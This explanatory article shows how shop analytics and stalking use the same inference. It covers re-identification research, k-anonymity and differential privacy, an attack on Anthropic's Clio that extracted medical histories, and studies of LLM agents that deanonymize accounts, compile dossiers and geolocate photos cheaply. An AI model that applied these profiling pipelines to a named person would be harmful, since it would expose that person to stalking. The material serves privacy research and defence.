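# Telling legitimate customer analytics from requests to profile a person for stalking

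## The same inference in marketing and in stalking

Customer analytics uses records about customers, such as what they bought and which emails they opened, to group them and predict what they will do next. Retailers, banks and phone companies use it to choose who receives which offer. Much of this is attribute inference, which means deriving a trait that someone never stated from other data about them. For example, a shop may infer from a change in purchases that a household is expecting a baby. A would-be stalker can use similar reasoning on the traces one woman leaves to work out where she lives and when she is alone.

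AI assistants can now do either analysis from plain-language instructions, so the companies that build them have to decide which requests the assistants should carry out. Here, the requester is the person or company that asks for the analysis, and the subject is the person the data or inference is about. An assistant typically sees the requester's words and any data supplied with them. It can seldom check who is asking, and the subject is not there to object.

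### How a shop gets from records to a message

*Latent Customer Segmentation and Value-Based Recommendation Leveraging a Two-Stage Model* (Gopalakrishnan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Walmart has run since April 2024. The system uses a log of each customer's behaviour, which includes purchases and every view of, or click on, a banner or campaign across Walmart's websites and phone apps. Its records also include traits such as family type and "price affinity".

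Analysts reduce each log to a few numbers, called features. One common method, RFM, uses recency (how long ago the customer last bought), frequency (how often she buys) and monetary value (how much she spends). According to *An Analytical Multiple Criteria Framework for Temporal and Dynamic Business-to-Business Customer Segmentation* (2026), analysts usually score customers by ranking them all on each measure and dividing the ranking into fifths. A customer in the top fifth on all three would score 5-5-5, and someone who bought one cheap item two years ago might score 1-1-1.

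Next, the company groups its customers, often with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm treats each customer as a point whose coordinates are her features, places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each customer to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its customers and repeats the assignment and the move until the assignments stop changing. Each resulting cluster can serve as a segment, a group of customers with shared traits whom the company treats alike.

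Segmentation used to need an analyst. In *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (2026), researchers had a framework of AI agents segment a British online shop's customers from 541,909 transactions, with only natural-language input. The agents produced five alternative methods, the best of which reached a silhouette score of 0.53. This score runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that customers closely resemble others in their own group and differ from those in the nearest other group. The segments were less balanced than the ones experts had designed, but the overall ranking of customers agreed. This is plainly useful for a small shop, but it also means that fewer people, whatever their purpose, are now stopped by a lack of technical skill.

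Many companies then score every account. Walmart wanted to find customers who would buy only if they saw a campaign, since an offer to anyone else wastes money. Its logs don't record why a customer bought, so the system first labels everyone who responded to the campaign as persuaded by it. During training, if the model's estimated probability that one of these customers was persuaded is at or below a set threshold, the system relabels her as someone who would have bought anyway. Each customer's final score is the estimated probability that she will buy only if she sees the campaign. Walmart updates the scores daily and chooses the highest-scoring customers for its email list.

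Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the scores on 10.8 million people, comparing the highest-scoring customers with a random group of the same size. Among people who had never taken part in a Walmart campaign, 0.34% of the high scorers bought something, against 0.17% of the random group, a difference of about 17 buyers in every 10,000. Among lapsed customers, the figures were 0.76% and 0.68%. In an earlier offline test, a campaign had actually influenced only 45% of the customers the model picked. Marketers tolerate that much error because a wrong guess means only that someone gets an unwanted email.

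The last step is choosing the message. *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention* (2025) pairs new customers with welcome campaigns and lost ones with win-back discounts. A telecom tool in *Data-Driven Telecom Marketing Optimization* (2026) recommends "Personalized Retention" for valuable customers who seem likely to leave, and a cheaper approach for those who seem likely to stay. In both designs the segment determines the message, and nobody at the company needs to think about any one customer.

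### The same steps with another target

The steps work just as well for a trait the subject would rather keep private. The best-known case comes from the American retailer Target, where marketers asked the statistician Andrew Pole whether he could identify a pregnant customer "even if she didn't want us to know". According to Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), Pole started with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had willingly given their due dates. He looked for purchases that changed as the date approached, such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements, and used about 25 products together to calculate a pregnancy score and estimate a due date. He then applied the model to every regular female shopper in the national database and obtained a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. Target could therefore use what women on the registry had volunteered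 to infer the same fact about women who had not disclosed it.

After some recipients reacted badly to the offers, Target began placing advertisements for lawn mowers and wineglasses beside those for nappies so that the selection looked random. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but declined to say which. The pregnancy model has support beyond Duhigg's account. In KDnuggets' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (2014), the consultant who tipped him off recalls sending him to an online video of a talk by Pole. There is less support for the story that made the article famous, in which a father complains about baby coupons addressed to his teenage daughter and later learns that she is pregnant. That story comes from one employee who took part in the conversation.

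Location data bring the method closer to stalking. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, issued its *Mobilewalla Complaint* about a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct dealings. According to the complaint, Mobilewalla gathered phone locations largely from the automated auctions that fill advertising space in apps. In 2019 alone it collected over 273 million advertising identifiers (codes that mark individual phones) with location information. It sorted phones by the places they had visited into segments such as "Music Lovers", and a client could also order a segment of pregnant women. Mobilewalla also derived home addresses from these location histories, and in a March 2020 email its chief executive called its method more accurate than its competitors'. One client proposed to mark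 out the homes of people relevant to a private lawsuit and trace where they had travelled over the previous two years.

The FTC named stalking among the harms that such a store of data makes possible. It described no stalker who had used Mobilewalla, so its complaint is evidence that the data could enable stalking, but not of how often it did. Mobilewalla settled while denying wrongdoing, and one commissioner dissented, according to Mobile Marketing Reads's *FTC targets Mobilewalla over use of real-time bidding location data*. The FTC later finalised an order banning the company from selling sensitive location data. A second broker, Kochava, agreed to similar terms in a proposed settlement in May 2026. The FTC had accused Kochava of linking precise locations to names and home addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026).

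A stalker can apply the same inference to one named woman instead of a customer base. The records are whatever she and other people have left visible, or whatever a broker sells. The features are places and times, and the trait to infer is her address or the hours when nobody else is at home. There is no grouping step, and the prediction relies on her own past instead of other customers' behavior, so what she did on most Tuesdays is a guide to next Tuesday. The output is a dossier, a profile of a named person from several sources. The stalker uses it to choose when to turn up, whereas the shop used its analysis to choose a message. Errors also have different consequences, since a wrong address sends him to a stranger's door.

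### What stalking is, and ordinary reasons to look someone up

*What is stalking?*, a guide from the Stalking Prevention, Awareness, and Resource Center (SPARC) in the United States, describes stalking as repeated conduct aimed at a particular person that would make a reasonable person afraid for themselves or others, or cause them serious distress. Two incidents are enough to make a pattern, although the legal definition varies by state. SPARC estimates that one in three women and one in six men are stalked in their lifetime, most often by someone they know, such as a former partner or an acquaintance.

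Many acts of stalking look harmless to outsiders. In an example from SPARC, a woman who recently moved to escape an abusive ex-boyfriend receives a bouquet of roses from him. She didn't think he knew her new address, so the flowers frighten her because they show that he has found her. Inferring where someone lives can therefore be part of the harm, even before the stalker does anything that would alarm a bystander.

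People also have good reasons to look up one person. A process server has to find a defendant to serve court papers. Journalists check what a politician owns and whom he meets. A tenant may want to know whether a landlord owns the flat, and someone about to meet a stranger from a dating app may want to confirm that the name and the job are real. A survivor of abuse planning for her safety may need to know how much a search would reveal about her, or whether the man she left has moved to her town, and she could ask "where does he live now?" in exactly the words a stalker would use.

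### Two opposite meanings of "aggregation"

Discussions of this problem often get confused over the word "aggregation". In analytics, it means combining many people's data until the result describes a group. The California Legislature uses the word in the same sense, defining "aggregate consumer information" as "information that relates to a group or category of consumers", without individual identities and without a reasonable way to link it back to any consumer or household. The Civil Code adds that deidentifying individual records does not make them aggregate, so a file of 40,000 customers with the names deleted is still a set of individual records.

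Privacy scholars use "aggregation" to mean nearly the opposite. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, defines it as the combination of "various pieces of data about a person", which can reveal facts she did not expect anyone to know when she gave out the pieces. Solove (2002) applied the idea to public records. Each record may be open to anyone, but together they form what he calls a digital biography.

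A promise to use data "only in aggregate" is reassuring if it means pooling, which is combining many people's data to describe a group. It is alarming if it means compiling, which is combining many facts about one person. As a pool grows, each member usually matters less to the result, whereas the requester learns more about the person with each fact compiled.

Biographers and doctors routinely compile facts about one person, and Solove says that no activity in his catalogue of privacy problems, compiling included, is wrong in itself. María Angel and Ryan Calo have objected that the catalogue gives no usable test of what counts as a privacy problem. In *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), Solove replies that a single strict definition would leave real harms outside the law. Whoever is right, an AI system that recognises a request as compiling still has to decide whether to help.

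### Six requests and four candidate dividing lines

Six requests cover most of the ground between the shop and the stalker.

- **(A)** Split 40,000 customers into segments by their purchases.
- **(B)** Score each account in order to choose an email offer.
- **(C)** Infer which customers are pregnant.
- **(D)** List the customers of one segment who live in one building.
- **(E)** Summarise a named business contact from public pages before a meeting.
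- **(F)** Work out where a named former colleague lives and when she is alone.

Request A is close to what the agents did with the British shop's transactions. Walmart does B every day, and Pole's marketing colleagues asked him to do C. D narrows an ordinary marketing file to a handful of people at one address. E and F both compile facts about one named person, possibly from some of the same pages.

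Four features of a request could separate those an AI system should carry out from those it should decline. One is pooling, which is whether the result describes a group or a single person. A table of average spending by segment pools the data, while a list of names from the same file does not. Request B is hard to classify by this feature because the model learns from millions of customers but produces a separate number for each.

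Another is identifiability, or how easily someone can tie the data to a particular person. Data without names may still allow singling out, which means isolating one person's record from the rest. Mobilewalla's phone identifiers contained no names, but the FTC alleged that buyers could still use them to identify people.

A third possible distinction is whether the subject consented. The women on Target's registry agreed to give the store their due dates, but the other shoppers on Pole's list did not. Some theorists would look instead at the norms of the setting in which the subject shared the information, an approach they call contextual integrity.

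The last is the requester's apparent purpose. An intent signal is something in a request or its context that makes a harmful or harmless purpose more likely. In F, the requester's interest in when the woman is alone and their history with her both suggest a harmful purpose. A process server's request might include a case number, which suggests a harmless one, though anyone could make up a case number.

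## How many people a description fits

Pooling and identifiability both depend on how many people a description fits. Average spending in a segment describes thousands of customers, whereas "the dentist at number 14 who keeps bees" describes one person without naming her. A company could set a minimum, for example by allowing its AI system to report only on groups of fifty or more people. Whether such a rule would work depends on how quickly ordinary facts, when combined, reduce the number of people who fit.

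### Narrowing a city to one woman

Suppose a requester is looking for a woman in a city of 500,000 people and knows her age, job and hobby. Half the residents are female. If 3% of those are her age, 2% of those women do her job and 5% of those share her hobby, about 7.5 people fit the description. Adding a trait that a tenth of them have brings the number below one.

| What the requester knows | Share who fit | People left | Bits supplied |
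|---|---|---|---|
| City | all | 500,000 | – |
| Sex | 50% | 250,000 | 1.0 |
| Age | 3% | 7,500 | 5.1 |
| Job | 2% | 150 | 5.6 |
| Hobby | 5% | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| One more trait | 10% | 0.75 | 3.3 |

The last column measures identifying information in bits. A fact that halves the number of people who fit the description supplies one bit, a fact that cuts it to a quarter supplies two, and a trait shared by a fraction p of people supplies log₂(1/p). Picking one person out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is about 18.9 for this city and about 33 for everyone alive. The first four traits supply 16.0 bits, and the fifth brings the total to 19.3. Picking her out of the whole world instead of the city would take only another 14 bits, or two to three more facts as identifying as her job.

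The result of 0.75 people is roughly the average number of people who fit the description besides the woman herself. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the chance that none of the other n − 1 people fits as (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the probability that a random person does. Here that chance is about 47%. A requester who finds one woman who fits and assumes she is the right one would be correct about 70% of the time, compared with about 13% if he used only the first four traits. So "fewer than one person" means that a match is probably right, but there is still a fair chance that it is a stranger.

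This multiplication assumes that the traits are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the odds of another, and real traits rarely are. If half the women of her age and job share her hobby, as might happen with sports teachers who run, then 75 people fit instead of 7.5, and the hobby supplies one bit instead of 4.3. Multiplying can also give too high a count. Almost nobody is both 25 and a judge, so multiplying the share of people who are 25 by the share who are judges overestimates how many are both. Cook makes the same kind of estimate for the United States in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*. He gets 29.7 bits from postcode, sex and birth date, where singling out one person takes between 28 and 29, and he warns that sex and age are not independent because women live longer. Rocher and his colleagues reduce this problem with a statistical model that estimates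 from the data how traits go together.

### What researchers found when they counted

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made the best-known count in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000). She first looked at a voter list with 54,805 names. Two sexes, five postcodes and a hundred years of birthdays allow 365,000 combinations, so most voters would have one to themselves if they were spread evenly. She then used the 1990 census to study the whole US population. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, she found that sex, full birth date and five-digit postcode were probably enough to single out 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share was 53% with the town in place of the postcode, and 18% with the county.

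The standard 87% figure may be too high. Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Even at that rate, three facts that many people's colleagues know are enough to single out most people in the country.

Companies that release data without names often argue that a release usually covers only some of the population, so a record that matches one man may belong to someone else who resembles him. Rocher and colleagues tested this defence by building 210 test populations from census and survey data and training their model on small samples, often 1% of the people. When the model rated a record as more than 95% likely to be unique in the full population, it was wrong for fewer than 7% of such records on average. They also estimated that Sweeney had a 77% chance of being right when she picked out the medical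 records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, birth date and sex. If the records had also shown that he had five children, her chance would have been 99.8%. Fifteen demographic traits would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, a figure that the paper's abstract applies to Americans in general.

Details about a person's movements reduce the number of possible matches even faster. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave each phone's position once an hour, to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser gave little protection. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would leave about four-fifths as many people unique.

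Critics replied that 1.5 million people is a small population. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested his method on three months of phone data from a million people. From a sample of 200,000, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true share was about 70%. The paper's own model estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. That figure is an extrapolation, and the lowest share the paper could prove was 22% with four points and 87% with five. Even 22% would mean the dataset protected anonymity poorly.

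A description can also rest on facts that don't seem identifying. Hayes (2014) points out that the list of web addresses someone visits in a week is surely unique to that person, and that a few companies track people by the list of fonts in their browsers.

To name a person whose traits are unique in a file, the file's holder still needs another source that connects those traits to a name, as the voter list did for Sweeney. This matters a great deal for a marketing department with a customer file and no interest in anyone's identity, but much less in request F, where the requester wants a former colleague's address and habits. He already has her name, and he knows several places and times from having worked with her.

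### Aiming an advertisement at one person

Advertising platforms find the people who fit a buyer's description, so they are a practical test of the arithmetic. González-Cabañas and colleagues (2021) asked how many of the interests that Facebook assigns to its users are enough to describe only one of them. Their later paper, *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023), restates the finding that four rare interests, or 22 chosen at random, made a user unique with 90% probability among almost 3 billion. Narrowing 3 billion people to one takes 22 interests if each keeps, on average, a little over a third of the people left, or four if each keeps fewer than one in 200. On LinkedIn, where people publish their skills so that strangers will find them, a location and five professional skills made a user unique with 75% probability among about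 970 million.

In 2017 Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington tested whether a private individual could track someone by buying ads. They spent about $1,000 with one advertising network and aimed the ads at particular phones through their advertising IDs. The network reported where its ads appeared, which gave the buyer a phone's position to within about 8 metres. The owner didn't have to click on anything. During one morning commute the team located a phone at home, a coffee shop, a bus stop and the office. They could also learn that a person had arrived at a place chosen in advance within ten minutes of the arrival, and see which apps the person was using.

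The method worked only while the person had an app with advertisements open and stayed in one place for about four minutes, so the team lost the phone whenever its owner was walking or on the bus. The buyer also had to know the phone's identifier beforehand. The experiment is nine years old and used a single network, so it is weak evidence about what any given platform permits now. It did show that a jealous partner could afford a kind of surveillance that most people associate with governments. Vines made the same comparison, naming a "jealous spouse" alongside foreign intelligence agents.

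*ADINT*, the University of Washington's page of questions and answers about the study, recommends that every network vet buyers more carefully and make sure an advertisement reaches a minimum number of people and a minimum number of locations. A minimum audience stops this kind of tracking only if the network counts people after applying all of the buyer's conditions, including place and time. An audience of a thousand phones in a city may shrink to one woman's phone when the buyer limits it to her address. The same applies to interests. Any one of the 22 may have millions of followers, so a platform has to count the people who have all of them.

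### Hiding in a group, and its limits

The classic form of a minimum group size is k-anonymity, which Sweeney set out in 2002. A set of records is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on every trait an outsider might already know. To achieve this, the publisher makes the data coarser, for instance by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands and postcodes with districts, and removes any records that still match too few others. If a shop does this to its purchase records with k = 5, a man who knows that his neighbour is a 34-year-old woman from a certain district will find at least five records that could be hers and can't tell which one is.

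But if all five records show a pregnancy test, he learns what she bought even though her record is in a group of five, as the definition requires. A larger k makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, lists a version of this among the harms it tries to prevent when it publishes usage data. Its example in the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (Anthropic, 2026) is learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation.

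The definition is also weak where it says "might already know", because the publisher has to guess what that covers. For a customer file, age, sex and district may be a sensible guess. For location records, somebody could remember where a person was at any hour of any day, and few people are in the same places as anyone else for many of those hours. This is why coarser phone data gave so little protection in the uniqueness studies.

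Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the method that produces a result, and it holds whatever the reader of the result already knows. Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the result would have been almost as likely without that person's data.

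Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a system that sorts records into groups and adds a random whole number, positive or negative, to the size of each, with large changes exponentially less likely than small ones. The system then drops every group whose noisy size is below 50. If the threshold were applied to exact sizes, someone who knew 49 members of a group could tell from its publication that a fiftieth person belonged to it. With noise, they can't be sure, because a group of 49 is sometimes published and a group of 50 is sometimes dropped.

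Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about the people whose data produced it, but not what others can infer about a person from a general pattern. Target could have trained its pregnancy model with a strict privacy guarantee for every woman on the baby-shower registry and then used the model on any other shopper. That shopper would still have received the same coupons.

### Clio, a system that reports only on groups

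An AI company that wants to know how people use its assistant has the same problem as a shop, but its data is more intimate. Anthropic uses a system it first named Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries with k-means, an algorithm many shops use to group customers, and discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It counts accounts too because one user could have enough conversations to fill a group alone. A model then writes a title and short description for each remaining group. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

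Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include facts that point to a village of 100 people or a business of 15. They had a model grade text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and accepted a grade of 3, meaning the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text scored below 3. After summarization, about 1.5% did, and no group description scored 3 or lower. The grader had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, although it was a model grading the output of other models. The team didn't offer a formal guarantee because, they write, k-anonymity and differential privacy are hard to apply to free text.

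Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes three outside teams that each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations and saw only the grouped results. Anthropic also gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from those results. The group identified nobody, but it connected one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum numbers substantially.

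Other tests showed weaker protection. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system with invented medical conversations and extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, despite the minimum group size. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult in practice for the reward, while the researchers think Anthropic's audit assumed too weak an attacker. Setting a minimum group size doesn't resolve this disagreement about how much effort to expect from an attacker.

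Anthropic also describes a leak that can happen without an attack. If the system reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, a reader can infer that the remaining conversation was in the category omitted for being too small. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it exposes someone. Similarly, it sets no fixed minimum size for a safe group. It is much less concerned about narrowing a cluster to twenty people who like swimming than to twenty people who want advice on leaving a partner.

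### Applying a minimum to the six requests

A minimum group size separates request A from request D. Splitting 40,000 customers into ten segments gives groups of 4,000 on average, and the AI system can merge or drop any segment that is too small. The customers in one segment who live in one building may number three or four. With a minimum of 50, the system would carry out A and decline D without having to guess anyone's motives. The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, so it makes a good default for any request that only needs a table of groups.

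Counting how many people a description fits works badly for the email scores in B and the pregnancy predictions in C, which are long lists with one customer on each line. A system that counts everyone on the list approves both requests, while one that counts the people on each line refuses both, including routine decisions about who gets a discount code. C is more troubling than B because of the trait it predicts, but the count is the same for both.

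A minimum group size for each answer also doesn't limit what a series of answers reveals. If the minimum is 50, a system can report the average spending of 51 customers and then of 50 of them, and the two averages together give the exact spending of the customer left out of the second group. A system that judges each request separately will miss this, so it would need to keep track of earlier requests or add noise to its answers.

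The rule doesn't help with E and F, because the description fits only one person in each. A system that refused every request about a single person would turn away the man who wants to know when his former colleague is alone, but also the salesperson preparing for a meeting and the process server.

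## Experiments on what language models can work out about one person

When a request is about one named person, as in E and F, it matters how much an AI system could tell the requester by helping. Since 2023, researchers have given language models a stranger's writing and asked for the writer's age or home town. They have also tested deanonymization (linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real identity) and had AI agents compile dossiers from little more than a name and an employer.

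### Traits inferred from forum comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling them by hand for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. Nine models then guessed the same traits from the comments. GPT-4, the best, agreed with the labellers on 85.5% of traits with its first guess and on 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), and scored 86% on location.

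"Accuracy" here means agreement with human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users. The readers may have made some of the same mistakes as the model. But unlike GPT-4, they could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, such as one for people in Houston. The team estimated that a model needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers did.

The clues were often slight. In one example, which the researchers wrote to resemble the real comments, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

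The team also ran the comments through a commercial anonymization tool, which deleted the places, dates, ages and organisations it detected. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. Deletion worked best where someone had stated the trait outright. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the traits that labellers had found easiest and by about 8 points on the hardest, which were a very small group.

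### Linking an account to a name

Identifying a writer takes more than knowing that she is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that models could also do most of the remaining work of identification. First, a model extracts details from someone's posts that might identify the writer, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. The system then searches a large pool of profiles for the most similar ones. Finally, a model compares the leading candidates with the original posts in detail and picks one or none. It also gives a confidence score, so the researchers can set a minimum score for naming anyone.

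The team tested the system on people who had already revealed their identities, because it couldn't have checked the results for anonymous users. It found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system had to find each person's forum account in a pool of about 89,000.

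Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all findable people whom it matches correctly. At 99% precision, the system reached 45.1% recall, so it correctly matched about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. An older method, which the team adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, reached 0.1% recall, or about one person. Without the detailed comparison, the system reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the model's ability to compare candidates.

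Enlarging the pool of accounts made people only somewhat harder to match. As the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. The team roughly extrapolates that it would be about 45% for a million accounts. How much a person had written made a bigger difference. In another test, the researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each and tried to match the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

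The researchers also let an AI agent search the open web instead of a fixed pool. They gave it descriptions of 338 Hacker News users without their names, and it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. It then tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It named 11, and the team judged 9 of them to be right but did not release the names. Nobody could confirm those 9, so they are weaker evidence than the Hacker News results.

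People who link a forum account to their professional profile probably care less about anonymity than most, and may write more freely about their work, so recall would be lower for a careful pseudonymous user. Lermen and colleagues expect precision to fall less than recall, because a well-calibrated system can abstain when it has little evidence.

### Results from late 2026

Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models in October 2026 in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 fictional interviews about using AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had hosted a question-and-answer session on Reddit under their own identity. Reviewers removed people's names and other direct identifiers. The researchers then told 15 combinations of models and settings, most with web search, to identify the interviewee.

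The best five systems named between 47% and 48% of the people. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, so no company can monitor every use of them. Three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, from what they had learned in training.

The models' confidence ratings were often a good guide to which answers were right. For six of the combinations with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names the models offered were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they marked as high-confidence. A requester with no investigative experience could use those ratings to decide which answers to trust.

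These interviewees had all sought public attention, and Wen and Li warn against treating the figures as the risk for the general population. Their results on real data suggest a much lower rate. They searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a smaller model for that search and counted only matches that passed several rounds of checking, so the true share may be higher, but it is probably still far below 47%.

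### Wrong names

Even a system with a low error rate can produce mostly wrong names if few of the people it looks for are findable. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of targets who are in the pool at all, T is the share of those whom the system matches correctly, M is the share whom it matches to someone else, and F is the share of absent targets for whom it names anybody. Suppose that T is 50% and that M and F are both 1%. If half the targets are in the pool, 96% of the system's answers are right. If only one target in a hundred is there, two answers in three point to a stranger.

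The system can reduce false matches by requiring more confidence before it answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. But a man who wants an answer about one particular woman has little reason to require that much confidence.

The models that Wen and Li tested often named the wrong person. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model settled on a different answer, that answer was a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Wen and Li conclude that a defence which steers the model towards somebody else only moves the harm to that person.

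### From a name and an employer to a dossier

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started their system with a name and an employer, which the requester in F already has. They distinguish three tiers of information by how much work it takes to obtain. Anyone can find stated information, such as an email address, by searching. Inferred information follows from a single source that doesn't state it, as Melbourne follows from the hook turn. Compiled information, such as a weekly routine, requires combining several sources.

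For the main test, 30 first authors from a computer science conference agreed to let the system search for them. It started with each person's full name and main affiliation. It then searched the public web repeatedly, keeping what seemed to be about the right person and using that to decide what to search for next. Human reviewers checked every fact. For comparison, three doctoral students in computer science did the same task by hand.

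| Who compiled the dossier | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| System using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| System using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| System using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as over 90% accuracy in under ten minutes for less than $3, but these figures come from different runs. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes. GPT-4o took under ten minutes but declined 30% of the runs. The students made no mistakes, whereas the Gemini dossiers contained about seven wrong facts each and the GPT-4.1 dossiers about twenty. Three students also do not represent professional investigators well, but the comparison still shows that a program can find several times as many correct facts as an educated person in a similar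 time, for less than $3.

Building this system required researchers, but a consumer product can do part of the same work. GPT-4o, using its ordinary web search and reasoning, found about nine facts per person with the same 92% accuracy. Cost and skill are no longer much of an obstacle to investigating people who have left a reasonable amount of information online.

Researchers with public CVs are easy subjects, and a name plus a university usually points to one person. The team therefore repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own dossiers. The system found about 68 facts per volunteer in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It used GPT-4.1, which had scored only 79% when the reviewers did the checking, so the volunteers may have been more lenient. Chen and colleagues also point out that someone with a common name, such as John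 Smith, takes much more effort to distinguish from others who share it. A woman with a common name and few traces online would be harder to profile, and the system would have more chances to attribute other people's details to her.

The dossier on one volunteer was close to what the requester in F wants. From posts about cafés and restaurants, the system worked out the person's weekly travel between two cities, the location of the family home and their approximate income. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had revealed any of it.

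### How serious people think each tier is

Chen and colleagues asked another 60 people to rate the three tiers in six situations, including dating, online gaming and dealings with neighbours. Participants found inferred information more invasive than stated information, and compiled information the most invasive. That supports Solove's concern about compiling. However, they disagreed sharply about a stranger profiling someone from public data, which some considered no invasion of privacy and others a severe one.

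They also rated kinds of information on a scale from 1 to 7. Location scored 6.9 and contact details 6.8, while professional accomplishments scored 3.1. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text summary puts most categories between 4 and 5 and its table doesn't. The sample came from academic mailing lists and networks and was 69% male, so it may not reflect the views of the women who are most often stalked.

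The system was most accurate about accomplishments, the topic people minded least, with 97% of its facts correct. But 87% of its facts about location were also correct. It found almost nothing about health, which people rarely post about.

### Why the information is there to find

Chen and colleagues trace this exposure to six properties of public information. It is persistent, because archives and copies outlast the original page. It is linkable, because people connect their accounts or reuse a username. It is machine-readable, because software can search the text in a photograph or a file's metadata. It is identifiable when a few details or an unusual nickname fit only one person. It is inferable, because what someone likes and follows can suggest their politics. It is also composable, because a workplace from one site and gym visits from another can together reveal a daily route.

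The person being profiled controls only part of this information. Much of what the system found about the conference authors came from university and academic pages. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent.

### Photographs

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even when its owner has removed the GPS data. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in six parts of California with their own phones, posing for many of them to imitate social media posts. They compared 13 models with 268 people who had little or no experience of locating photographs. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres) of the true location, the threshold for precise location in California's privacy law. On the first guess, Gemini 2.5 Pro was precise for 19.7% of the photographs, GPT-5 for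 17.4% and the people for 6.0%.

A circle with that radius covers almost one square kilometre. In a district with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a correct guess would narrow the earlier example's city of 500,000 to about 5,000 people, or one in a hundred. That supplies 6.6 bits, more than any single trait in the example. One photograph will therefore seldom reveal an address by itself, but it could easily be enough to identify someone when combined with an age and a job.

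The models relied on architecture, vegetation, lighting, street signs, number plates and rubbish bins. Blurring the obvious clues left the others visible. A separate safety model labelled the requests as safe. Photographs taken at private homes were harder to locate than pictures of a person in a public place.
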